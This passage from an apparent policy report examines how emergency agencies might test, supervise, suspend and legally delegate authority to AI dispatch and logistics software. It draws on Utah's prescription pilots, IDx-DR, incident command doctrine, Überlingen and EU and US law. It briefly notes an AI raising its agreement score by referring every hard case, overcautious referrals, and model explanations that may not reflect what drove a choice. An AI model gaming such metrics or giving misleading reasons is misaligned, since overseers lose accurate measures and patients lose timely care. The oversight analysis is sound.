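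In Utah's earlier pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Whether it would meet a 95 percent target for agreement with physicians depends on how agreement is defined. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) reports that at least one of two physicians agreed with 97 percent of those recommendations, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts physicians' agreement at 91 percent.

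The AI referred the remaining 28 percent of cases to a physician, and the physicians considered 31 percent of those referrals, or about 9 percent of all cases, overcautious. Such caution is welcome at first, but an AI can raise its agreement rate by referring every difficult case, so an agency should limit referrals too. Fierce Healthcare notes that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and that the state has begun an independent review.

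The renewal pilot grades disagreements by their risk to the patient, which a percentage alone does not show. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that none so far had been rated above "minor-to-moderate". The pilot has also moved slowly. Utah and Doctronic signed their agreement in January 2026, and a practitioner was still authorising every request in early November.

### What 100 cases can show

Suppose physicians would agree with an AI 90 percent of the time in the long run. In a test of 100 cases, it would still have about a 6 percent chance of reaching 95 agreements. An AI with a true rate of 92 percent would have an 18 percent chance. One that met the target exactly, at 95 percent, would fail 38 percent of the time. So 100 cases can screen out a poor system, but they can't reliably separate an adequate one from one that falls slightly short. (Nolla Health had already reported more than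 96 percent agreement before the pilot, so the target asked for no improvement.)

The condition of no serious adverse events is even weaker. By the failure-free formula, 100 cases without such an event rule out a rate above about 3 percent, and 500 rule out a rate above about 0.6 percent. The first 100 cases also do not test the AI alone, because patients received only prescriptions that a physician had approved.

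For acne cream this may be enough. The worst likely result is a rash or a wasted month, patients can message a physician at any time, and the state can end the pilot. Disasters differ in several ways that matter:

- One patient's cream takes nothing from another patient, but an ambulance sent to one caller is unavailable to the next. Errors can therefore spread through the queue, as they did in London in 1992.
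- A hundred acne patients are nearly a hundred separate tests. A hundred decisions in one flood may all depend on the same wrong map.
- A physician who reviews a prescription a week later can still change it. A control room making fifty decisions a day would make 350 before a weekly review began, and no review could bring back a patient who had died.
- Acne cases in month six will look much like those in month one, whereas an agency needs its AI most when conditions are furthest from normal.

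An agency can copy the order of Utah's stages, but it should not copy the numbers.

### An eye test with thresholds fixed in advance

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised its first autonomous diagnostic AI, IDx-DR, which checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The system reads photographs taken in a primary care office and decides whether the patient should see a specialist, without a physician interpreting the images first.

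*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease the system was built to detect. The researchers set the accuracy thresholds before the trial, so the system could have failed to meet them.

| Measure | Threshold | Result | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
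| Specificity | Above 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The sensitivity estimate passed the 85 percent threshold, but its confidence interval extends below 82 percent because only 198 participants had the disease at the level the system was meant to detect. With that many patients, the whole interval would have been above 85 percent only if the system had found about 90 percent of them. When an agency writes a threshold into a promotion file, it should state whether the estimate or the lower end of the interval has to pass.

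The trial's standard of correctness was better than Utah's. An independent reading centre graded wider and more detailed images than the AI received, so the trial measured whether the AI found disease rather than whether it agreed with the doctor it might replace. The researchers also reported that the system could get a usable image 96.1 percent of the time. An ambulance service should likewise set a threshold for how often the AI gives no answer on a call.

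*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that more than 1,000 clinics use IDx-DR, by its manufacturer's count, and that the manufacturer accepts liability for the results by contract. It also reports that a competitor, EyeArt, won clearance in 2020. In Switzerland, two retinal specialists re-read 2,282 images from 1,141 patients whom IDx-DR had screened in routine care (Riotto, Gasser and colleagues, 2024, *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*). *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reports three more prospective studies, of a newer system, in over 1,200 patients. Most of its authors work for the company that makes that system.

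The eye system is a good precedent for how to test an AI, but giving it authority was easier to justify than it would be in emergency management. A specialist sees the patients it refers and corrects false alarms, and the disease usually progresses slowly enough for a later screening to catch a missed case. An ambulance service that misses a stroke has no comparable chance to correct the error.

### Testing the promoted arrangement

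A trial that gives the AI more authority should assign shifts at random to the new arrangement or the old one. If managers chose the shifts, they might try the AI on quiet Tuesdays and keep experienced nurses in charge on Saturday nights.

The number of shifts matters more than the number of calls. Suppose the share of shortages in which the sickest patient gets the first ambulance varies from shift to shift with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between the arrangements, the agency needs roughly this many shifts under each:

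16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

Detecting a difference of 4 points would take 100 shifts under each arrangement, or 100 days in total at two shifts a day. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take 400 shifts under each, or about 13 months in total. To show that the AI is no worse, the agency has to state the largest loss it would tolerate and use that as the difference in this calculation.

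Shifts also affect one another. If the AI leaves ambulances badly placed at seven in the evening, the nurses who take over start at a disadvantage, which makes the AI look better by comparison. Randomising whole weeks reduces this effect but leaves fewer units to compare. Randomising districts works if each has its own ambulances. The agency should count every call on an AI shift in the AI's results, including those that nurses had to handle because the software was down, since outages will affect patients too.

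Nobody can randomise enough disasters for a trial of this kind. To test an AI that restocks supplies, an agency could prepare two sets of districts with separate stocks before a storm season, then draw lots to decide which set the AI restocks. Even then, one bad storm would count as little more than one case. For rarer events, most of the evidence has to come from exercises, so the AI's authority should stay narrower.

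Before the trial starts, the agency should write down what would end it early. One rule could be to stop the trial the same day if the AI is confirmed to have left even one caller with stroke symptoms at the back of the queue. Other rules should cover gradual harm, such as longer waits in one district. Frequent checks raise the risk of a false finding. Someone who tests for a difference five times during a trial, at the usual 5 percent threshold, has about a 14 percent chance of finding one that isn't there. The agency should therefore fix the number of checks in advance and require stronger evidence to stop early because the AI seems better. It can accept weaker evidence to stop because of harm, since stopping only returns the control room to procedures its staff already know. A committee independent of the vendor should apply these rules.

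### Noticing that the AI has become worse

An AI that passed its trial can later become inappropriate for autonomous use because circumstances change, even if the system itself does not. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* makes this point and calls for written criteria for reducing, renewing or ending an AI's authority. For an AI in an ambulance control room, the change might be a hospital closing its emergency department or a new bus depot blocking a route that ambulances used.

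A sampled audit is slow to detect such a decline. Suppose the agency audits enough cases to expect nine errors at the old rate and raises the alarm if it finds 15 or more. It will have about a 4 percent chance of a false alarm and about a 79 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the error rate. The number of cases needed is 9 divided by the old error rate. The table assumes 50 decisions a day.

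| Old error rate | Audited cases needed | Time if reviewers read every case | Time with a 10 percent sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180 | 4 days | 5 weeks |
| 2% | 450 | 9 days | 3 months |
| 1% | 900 | 18 days | 6 months |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 6 months | 5 years |

If an agency reviews only a 10 percent sample, as planned for the last stage of the acne pilot, a doubling in the rate of missed emergencies could go unnoticed for half a year. The agency can shorten this delay by keeping a running score instead of waiting for a full batch. Each error raises the score, each correct decision lowers it slightly, and the score never drops below zero, so a burst of errors triggers an alarm early. The agency can also review every case in which harm is more likely, such as those where the caller rang back, the crew found the patient much sicker than the AI had estimated, or the patient died. It should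 report these cases separately, because they can't be used to estimate the average error rate.

Other measures change before outcomes do, so managers should watch how old the ambulance location data is, how often the AI declines to decide, how many calls it places in each category, and, where nurses can veto its decisions, how often they do. If the AI has put about 20 percent of calls in its top category for months and suddenly puts 35 percent there, either the city has changed or something is wrong with the data. Someone should find out which before the next audit is due.

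### Suspending authority and granting it again

Anyone on shift who makes or checks dispatch decisions should be able to suspend the AI at once, without asking permission or proving a fault. Restoring its authority should take longer and require a named official to explain in writing what went wrong. A needless suspension slows dispatch somewhat for a few hours, while a delayed one could let the AI repeat the same error across the whole queue. The software should also suspend itself when it leaves its operating limits.

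Utah's renewal pilot shows what can happen when the people who raise concerns lack this power. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members called for an immediate suspension. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and it described the board's role as advisory. That answer was reasonable at the time, but the board's objection will need a new one when the pilot enters its next phase, in which review comes soon after the prescription goes out.

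Utah can modify or cancel the renewal pilot if the AI misses its safety benchmarks. Under the 2025 text in FindLaw's *Utah Code § 13-72-302. Regulatory mitigation agreements*, it may also immediately remove a company that breaks the terms of its agreement. An agency buying dispatch software should write the same right into its contract so that a suspension doesn't lead to a dispute over fees.

When the AI stops, staff need a screen that shows every waiting call, every ambulance on its way and the time each ambulance's position was last confirmed. If the fault affects only one district or one type of call, staff can suspend the AI for that part and keep it running for the rest, provided the two do not share ambulances.

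Some changes should make the AI earn its authority again, and they are not all software updates:

| Change | What the agency should require |
|---|---|
| Correction to the screen layout that leaves the AI's choices the same | A check on stored cases, and a new planted-error test if nurses still have a veto |
| Retrained model, new map, new call form or new speech recognition | A comparison on stored cases, then silent running if any choice looks dangerous or many differ |
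| Fewer nurses on shift, or a shorter time to cancel | A return to approval of every case until planted-error tests succeed under the new conditions |
| New district or new hazard | Silent running there, with the existing authority unchanged elsewhere |
| New kind of decision | A separate promotion from the beginning |

Utah's contract for the acne pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), has a similar restriction. Any change to the company's plan needs written approval signed by all parties, and the company cannot use its special permission for services outside the plan. The permission expires after 12 months. An expiry date is useful for emergency agencies too, because someone has to review the evidence again even if nothing has visibly gone wrong.

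### Keeping staff able to take over

Suspension protects patients only if staff can still do the work. The best-known evidence that they may lose that ability comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares procedures that 19 experienced doctors did without AI before and after their four Polish centres introduced an AI to point out such growths. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after.

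The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. The confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Still, each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to get worse at them.

Research on pilots suggests that automation puts some mental skills at greater risk than manual ones. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental work that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Similarly, a control-room nurse might still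 be able to operate the radio and send an ambulance but no longer be able to keep track of where the fleet is.

An agency should therefore require regular work without the AI as a condition of promotion. One shift in ten is a reasonable starting point, though no study supports that exact share. The Polish doctors were still doing some procedures unaided when their results fell, so practice alone may not be enough. The agency also has to score the unaided shifts and compare them with the baseline it measured before it introduced the AI. If nurses used to misrank one call in ten, 90 unaided cases would give the agency a good chance of noticing that the rate had doubled. It could then add unaided shifts or training, and in the meantime it should not move the AI to a stage with less human checking.

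The old baseline also keeps later comparisons accurate. If nurses have lost skill, the AI will look better compared with them even if it has not improved.

When the AI is better than the staff, unaided shifts lead to more wrong choices. By the Swedish ambulance trial's estimates, working one shift in ten without the model, instead of always following it, would lower the share of correct choices by about one percentage point. Simulated shifts would avoid that loss and let staff rehearse what they most need to practise, a busy night with a dead network, but they take nurses off live calls. Using both is probably best, with at least one unannounced simulated outage a year for every nurse who might have to take over.

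## Fitting the AI into incident command

Even an AI that has passed its trials needs a place in the organisation that runs an incident. Crews must know whether its orders are valid, who supervises it, and what to do when a person orders something different. The Incident Command System, part of a wider doctrine called the National Incident Management System (NIMS), answers these questions for people. FEMA's *Course Introduction* dates the first NIMS document to 2004 and lists revisions in 2008 and 2017. The 2017 edition appears to be current. The Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* (2026) cites a federal statute that requires the department to use NIMS. In May 2026, a council reviewing FEMA recommended keeping the NIMS standards and expanding the national system for qualifying responders, according to NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026).

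### How an incident commander gets authority

FEMA defines command as directing, ordering or controlling under explicit authority from a statute, a regulation or a delegation. In most US jurisdictions, the chief elected official is responsible for protecting residents. An incident commander may already have enough authority through the job, as a fire chief usually does at a burning house. According to FEMA's *Lesson 3 Overview*, a commander needs a delegation from the elected official or the head of the agency if the incident is outside the commander's jurisdiction or existing authority, or if the law requires one.

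An official can delegate authority orally, but FEMA prefers that it be done in writing. FEMA lists nine things a delegation should cover, including legal and financial limits, reporting, priorities, communications and continuing evaluation. Its sample letter names the official the incident commander reports to and the person who stands in when that official is away. Officials remain responsible after they delegate, and FEMA's *Instructor Note* tells them to keep supervising and evaluating the commander they appointed.

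The commander keeps this authority until the incident ends, a relief commander takes over, or the official removes the commander for cause. When command transfers, the outgoing commander should brief the incoming one on everything essential to safe operations, and everyone working on the incident should learn of the change. If software is assigning water trucks, the briefing has to cover that too, or the new commander will be responsible for orders she doesn't know about.

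When command changes, it seems better for the outgoing commander to remain responsible until the incoming one has explicitly accepted the software's authority. If the agency instead made that authority lapse at every handover, staff would have to take over all the trucks in the middle of a briefing, perhaps twice a day.

Under the principle of unity of command, each person reports to only one supervisor. When a city sends an ambulance to a large incident such as a train crash, the crew reports to a supervisor at the scene. The ambulance service's operations centre can still support the crew, but FEMA does not allow that support to interfere with the chain of command at the incident. The same should apply to the service's dispatch software. If the software still lists the ambulance as available and sends it to a patient across town, the crew has orders from two places. Someone has to remove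 the ambulance from the software's control when it joins the incident and restore that control afterwards.

### The technical specialist's place

ICS already has a position, the technical specialist, for experts who advise but normally command no one. A specialist might be a hydrologist who tells planners when a river will crest, or an engineer who tells rescuers which wall could fall. Specialists advise the part of the organisation they are assigned to. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group's *Glossary of Terms* describes them as people with skills from a degree or industry training who may do the same work on a fire as in their regular jobs. The group sets no minimum qualifications for them and leaves the standards to each agency.

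Most AI in emergency management now fits this position, since planners can use or ignore its forecasts and damage maps. Loose entry standards are tolerable for human specialists because a qualified person decides what to do with their advice. The same standards are riskier for software if staff catch as few of its errors as the radiologists in the mammography experiments did.

An agency could give an AI a deciding role by making it a supervisor that crews report to, or by letting it issue orders in the name of a position that a person holds, such as the logistics section chief. The second option fits incident command doctrine better, because a driver who thinks an order is wrong can call a person who already has the authority to change it. However, issuing orders in the chief's name is honest only if the chief can keep up with them.

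FEMA's guideline for span of control is one supervisor to five subordinates, though it accepts other ratios. Software could send orders to fifty drivers, but the chief would still have to deal with every driver who found a road blocked or a shelter closed. Suppose the chief has 30 minutes of each hour for such problems and each takes 3 minutes, so the chief can handle 10 an hour. If 10 percent of orders cause a problem, the software can safely issue about 100 orders an hour. If the weather worsens and 40 percent cause a problem, the limit drops to 25. The agency should therefore limit the software to a rate of orders that would leave the chief able to handle the resulting problems in bad conditions.

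Wildland firefighting offers a precedent for acting before a senior person approves. The National Interagency Fire Center's *2026 Executive Summary of Changes* (2026) requires each local area to keep a written response plan, such as a set of run cards listing what to send to a new fire. Dispatch centres send those resources before notifying the duty officer. Land managers help write the plan, and staff must update the status of available crews and equipment every day.

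Managers can read a run card in advance to see what it will send, but they cannot review every choice a learned model might make. An agency could let the AI choose only among responses that managers have already approved, such as sending any one of three suitable engines to a fire. That would be a much smaller step than giving it an incident commander's general authority.

In *Keeping humans in the loop*, Kates and Martuscello argue for a different arrangement, in which emergency managers and AI agents work as a joint system and each contributes what it does best. This is a sensible way to design the work, since someone who understands the whole system is more likely to notice its weaknesses. The agency still has to decide whose order counts when the manager and the AI disagree.

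### How people qualify for a position

NIMS separates qualification, certification and credentialing, which people often confuse. A person qualifies for a position by meeting its standards for training, experience and fitness. The responsible agency, or a third party such as a medical licensing board, then certifies that the person has met them. Credentialing provides the proof, usually a card or badge. None of these steps gives a commander authority over a particular incident. That authority must come from her job or from a delegation.

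Much of the evidence for certification goes into a position task book, a list of tasks that evaluators sign off as they watch the candidate perform them. The State of Oregon's *Incident Commander PTB* requires evaluators to assess every task and lists the settings allowed for each, such as a classroom or a full-scale exercise. The State of Tennessee's *All Hazards Incident Management Teams (AHIMT)* requires at least two qualifying incidents, events, job activities or exercises. A 2018 standard from AHIMTA, an association of incident management teams, requires candidates to perform at least once on a real incident.

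People can also lose a qualification by not using it. US wildland fire standards have traditionally required someone to have performed well in the position, or a closely related one, within the past five years, or three for aviation and dispatch. Those periods may change, because NWCG's *NIMS Integration Subcommittee* lists all the group's publications as under revision.

An agency could adapt this system for an AI:

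| Step for a person | Possible equivalent for an AI |
|---|---|
| Course and examination | Replay of past cases, including their mistakes and missing data |
| Tasks signed off in exercises and on incidents | Exercises with deliberate faults, and silent running during real incidents |
| Evaluators who know the position | Reviewers who have done the job and do not work for the vendor |
| Certification by the agency | Approval of one software version for one decision |
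| Credential | A record that any crew or partner agency can check, showing what the AI may decide and where |
| Recent experience | Recent audited cases from the version now in use |

The main advantage of this model is that someone has to sign for each task. An evaluator might have to confirm that the software stopped assigning trucks when its road data was out of date, instead of accepting the vendor's general assurance that it handles missing data. The agency that bears the consequences would also make the final decision.

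### Where the comparison with people fails

A task book does not contain enough cases to establish a failure rate. By the failure-free formula, two incidents without a serious failure rule out only failure rates above 78 percent, and ten rule out only rates above 26 percent. Agencies put people in charge of fires after a handful of assignments, but no one would give software the same authority on that evidence.

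Agencies can qualify human commanders on little evidence because they already know a great deal about people. A commander who has qualified on ten fires has also spent years working with crews, reading weather and learning that maps can be wrong. At her first chemical fire, she may not know what to do, but she will probably recognise that it is different and call someone who does. Her evaluators also draw on their experience of many other commanders when they judge whether she is ready. They have no such experience with a new AI, and software that has handled ten river floods may treat a dam failure as another river flood. An agency that applied Tennessee's minimum of two to an AI would lack the background knowledge that makes that number reasonable for people.

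Human qualification has a weakness too. A signed task book records that someone completed the required tasks, but it doesn't measure how often certified commanders later make serious mistakes. Since an AI can be tested on thousands of cases, an agency may eventually know more about the AI's ordinary errors than about any commander's.

An evaluator can ask a commander why she sent a crew down a particular road, and her answer may reveal a misunderstanding that happened to do no harm. A language model can also give reasons, but they may not describe what produced its choice. However, the evaluator can restore the data the model had when it decided, mark one road as closed, and run the decision again, which nobody can do with a commander. A good evaluation would use many of these reruns and give the written reasons less weight.

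Professional discipline does not carry over to an AI. A commander has a reason to be careful because she can lose her certification for ignoring safety rules. An agency can withdraw software after a failure, but the prospect of withdrawal is no substitute for the risk of losing a career. Contracts and the law have to put the pressure to be careful on the vendor and the officials who approved the software.

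Copying makes the biggest practical difference. Suppose twenty counties face the same unusual flood and each commander has a 5 percent chance of badly misjudging it. If their errors are independent, about one county will get it wrong on average, and neighbours can send help. If all twenty use the same software with the same 5 percent chance of a shared fault, the average is still one county, but it comes from a 95 percent chance that none gets it wrong and a 5 percent chance that all twenty do. In the second case, there may be no neighbour able to help. (Real commanders are not fully independent either, since many took the same courses.)

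Using copies of the same AI across counties also spreads improvements. A vendor can correct a fault in every county, whereas a lesson from one commander's mistake helps other commanders only if they hear about it and remember it. This is an advantage provided each county tests the correction before relying on it. A state could also ask neighbouring counties to keep different fallback procedures, so that one fault is less likely to disable all of them.

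### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were on crossing paths at the same altitude over southern Germany. One air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of his conflict-warning system. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend.

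Seconds later, the Tupolev's automatic collision-avoidance system told its crew to climb. The systems on the two aircraft had coordinated by radio to choose opposite manoeuvres, so the Boeing's system told its crew to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed their system and the Tupolev's pilots followed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided near the town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

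Either the controller or the collision-avoidance system could have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed the same one. German investigators found that the international rules and the operators' instructions for the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described the system as an addition to air traffic control. The controller did not know what the system had told either crew to do, and he repeated his instruction to descend. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other after a controller's instructions similarly conflicted with the system's.

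The International Civil Aviation Organization clarified in 2003 that pilots must follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller has ordered the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The pilots tell the controller what they are doing. The controller stops trying to change that aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over, and then takes charge again.

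Aviation had specific reasons for putting the collision-avoidance system's instructions above the controller's, and few decisions in disaster logistics meet the same conditions. The system does one narrow job, has more current information about the other aircraft than the controller does, and acts when there may be less than a minute left. It also coordinates both manoeuvres, so a pilot who does the opposite of what it orders can make the other aircraft's manoeuvre dangerous. In disaster logistics, a supervisor standing beside a washed-out bridge has information that may not reach the software for an hour, and there is usually time to call a truck driver.

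For most logistics decisions, an order from the driver's supervisor should outrank the software's, but the supervisor also has to enter the change in the software. Suppose the software has sent one truck to a northern shelter and another to a southern one, and a supervisor redirects the first truck south. If nobody enters the change, both trucks arrive in the south while the software records the northern shelter as supplied. As at Überlingen, only one half of a coordinated pair has changed. An override should therefore count as incomplete until the software has a new plan or the supervisor has taken charge of both trucks.

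Fire station doors that open on an earthquake alert are closer to the aviation case. The machine's decision should override a person's for as long as the shaking lasts, and staff should know this before the first alert.

### What the written delegation should contain

FEMA's sample letter gives an incident commander "full authority and responsibility" for managing the incident within agency policy. That suits a person who can fill in what the letter leaves out. A delegation to software should instead list what the software may decide and leave everything else to people.

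In the example below, a county's emergency operations centre runs six water distribution points during a flood. FEMA's guidance allows a centre to run such sites so that the incident commander can concentrate on the incident. The numbers are illustrative.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which of the six points each loaded water truck goes to; the software cannot open or close a point |
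| Operating limits | River floods in this county, no more than 30 trucks, road data less than 30 minutes old, and enough water for the day's requests |
| Money | County trucks only; hiring others needs a person's approval |
| Supervising position | The centre's logistics section chief, or a named deputy |
| Override | The chief may change any order, and a driver may refuse one that is unsafe; the logistics desk enters the change immediately |
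| Conflict | An order from the driver's supervisor outranks the software's |
| Reporting | Deliveries, refusals and remaining stock every hour |
| Expiry | The end of the operational period, unless the next action plan renews the authority |
| Fallback | The chief assigns trucks from a printed priority list and a map that staff update by hand |

The county should name a position rather than an individual, because an individual will go home at the end of a shift. The position also has to be one that already has authority over the decision. The centre's chief would not have that authority if the incident commander's own logistics section were running the trucks.

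The limit on water supply exists because allocating scarce resources is the job of a multiagency coordination group. Once requests exceed supply, the software would be deciding who goes without. The group can make that choice in advance, for example by ruling that hospitals and shelters come before other sites, and the software could then keep operating under that rule during a shortage. Without such a rule, its authority should end when the shortage begins, even though its speed might be most useful then.

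The software's authority can expire through a routine that incident staff already follow. An incident action plan covers one operational period, the time set for a group of tasks, and lists what has to happen and who is responsible. If the software's authority is an entry in the plan, whoever approves the next plan has to decide whether to renew it. There may be no written plan in the first hours of a disaster, so the county also needs a standing delegation to cover those hours. FEMA already recognises standing delegations for people, and one for software could be as narrow as the run cards.

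The fallback must cover trucks already on the road. If the software has only lost its connection, drivers can finish their trips. If its road data are wrong, they should stop somewhere safe and call in, although thirty drivers calling at once would overwhelm one desk. The county could prepare a single radio message telling drivers which procedure to use. Staff also need to rehearse with the printed list.

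Someone should also check that the software enforces the letter's limits. If the letter limits the AI to 30 trucks but a technician has configured the software for 50, the written limit offers no protection. Before signing, the county can test each limit by trying to exceed it in an exercise, for example by adding a thirty-first truck or feeding in road data that are 31 minutes old.

### Mutual aid between agencies with different systems

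Mutual aid is the sharing of crews, equipment and supplies between agencies. All 50 states belong to a compact for sending aid across state lines, and neighbouring towns have their own agreements. Before an agency's resources go elsewhere, it has to check that it can manage without them and consent to sending them. The receiving agency can decline anything that does not meet its needs. If a county delegates control of its trucks to an AI, the AI therefore gains no power to take a neighbour's trucks or to lend the county's own to anyone else.

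It also gives the AI no power to send help that nobody has requested. FEMA warns that unrequested responders can deplete resources and burden the commander. Software that forecasts a neighbour's shortage could make this problem worse by sending twenty trucks before anyone there has a place to unload them. The software should alert the neighbour and let officials there request help.

Crews that arrive may have no connection to the host's software. The host can reasonably either give each crew a tablet or radio contact to keep the software's information current, or leave visiting crews outside the software's control and have a person assign them. The second option is less efficient, but it is safer than having the software assign crews based on estimated locations. Before its first assignment, a visiting crew also needs to know that some orders come from software and whom to call about a bad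 one.

Two AIs can conflict even when each works as intended. If neighboring counties' agencies share location data, an ambulance waiting near the county line could appear as available in both counties' software, and each system could send it to a different patient. The aircraft systems over Überlingen could coordinate because they followed a common technical standard. FEMA's suggested terms for mutual aid agreements cover how communications and computer systems share information but include nothing specific on how two automated systems should reconcile their orders, so the counties would have to add that themselves. The simplest rule is that only one system at a time can assign a vehicle, and control passes to the other only after both have confirmed the change.

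Mutual aid agreements normally recognise the other side's professional qualifications, so a paramedic can work across the border. Agencies should not automatically extend this recognition to an AI, because its approval, unlike a paramedic's training, depends on one county's roads, data and staffing. A neighbour could accept the first county's promotion file as evidence and still require silent running on its own calls. If the neighbour needs the AI during a disaster before that testing is complete, the AI can serve as a technical specialist while the neighbour's staff make the decisions.

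## Law, liability and who answers for a wrong decision

Even carefully tested software that makes binding decisions will sometimes send the only free ambulance to a man with indigestion while a woman who has fallen bleeds to death at home. The law sets conditions an emergency agency must meet before using the software, and determines whether anyone owes the woman's family an explanation or money. Lawmakers have recently written many rules about when agencies may use AI, but the rules on compensation are mostly older and often protect the agency better than the family.

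### Emergency calls under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, fire or ambulance crews, sets priorities for dispatching them, or triages emergency patients (Annex III, point 5(d)). The European Emergency Number Association (EENA) stresses in *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* that the Act does not ban these systems.

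An AI can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. One high-risk example in the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a set of worked examples, is software that listens to a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency and alerts the call-taker, who still decides. Another is a wildfire system that either dispatches crews or clearly recommends where to send them. Point 5(d) does not cover software that only transcribes calls, or general flood or wildfire forecasting with no link to dispatch. A system that prepares information for pre-positioning firefighters falls within the point but is exempt if analysts and the commander evaluate and confirm the priorities.

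These examples are the Commission's interpretation, which a court could reject. Its guidelines on high-risk uses were published as drafts on 19 May 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). They leave it unclear whether much of disaster logistics counts as high-risk. Software that sends water trucks to shelters is probably not dispatching "emergency first response services", although a bad allocation could do as much harm as a bad dispatch.

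The duties for Annex III uses do not apply until 2 December 2027, because an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). A system already in service by the new start date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case (Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). A control room that installs dispatch software in 2027 could therefore run it for nearly three years without meeting these duties. It can avoid this by making compliance from the first day a term of the contract.

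Once the duties apply, the company that provides the system must manage its risks, test its accuracy and build in automatic logging. *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (Springlex, 2024) requires the agency that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". A nurse who expects punishment for cancelling a sound order arguably lacks that authority, even if her job description grants it. Public bodies must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

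### Whether Article 14 forbids decisions without approval

SAPEA reads the human oversight requirement in Article 14 of the Act as ruling out systems that run with no person in routine operation, but the wording supports a narrower conclusion.

The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the system to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation, and stop it safely. This general list does not require them to approve each output before it takes effect.

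Article 14 requires human approval only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on a street camera. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on such a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers could have extended this rule to ambulance dispatch but did not. The article also makes oversight depend on the system's "level of autonomy", which implies that some high-risk systems act more independently than others. The Commission's examples of high-risk uses include software that dispatches 112 calls itself.

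A timed veto therefore looks lawful under Article 14, provided the nurse has a real chance to use it. Review after the fact is harder to defend, because nobody can usefully reverse a dispatch the next morning. It might still comply if someone on shift watches the system and can redirect an ambulance or stop the software. Auditing a sample of decisions with nobody watching live would probably not comply, and SAPEA seems to be right about that arrangement.

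There is no settled standard for how good human oversight has to be. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective or when overseers sufficiently recognise automation bias. An agency could plant errors and measure how many its overseers catch, which would at least give it a number to show a regulator. If nurses caught 2 in 10 wrong orders, for example, it would be hard to call their oversight effective.

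### The data protection rule on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may be the greater obstacle. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Choosing who waits for an ambulance surely has such an effect. An order that takes effect unless a nurse intervenes within twenty seconds probably counts as solely automated.

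A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if a nurse approves it. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a German company's calculation of a credit score was itself an automated decision when the lender drew heavily on the score. A lawyer could make the same argument about a control room where nurses accept nearly every ranking without reviewing it.

Article 22 has three exceptions. The first covers decisions necessary for a contract with the person, which does not apply to an emergency call. The second is explicit consent, but an unconscious patient cannot give it, and a neighbour who calls for her cannot give it either. That leaves the third, a national or EU law that authorises the decision and includes safeguards. Because dispatch relies on health data, the law must also serve a substantial public interest. A European ambulance service should therefore find such a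 law before it plans a trial of binding dispatch. It should also check the current wording of Article 22, which the Commission proposed loosening in November 2025, separately from the AI Act amendment.

Sending a water truck to a shelter raises fewer of these problems, because the decision usually concerns a place and the software may need no personal data.

### What US federal agencies must do

The main US document is the White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for decisions in safety-critical functions of emergency services. As under the EU Act, a system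 stays in the category even if a human oversees it.

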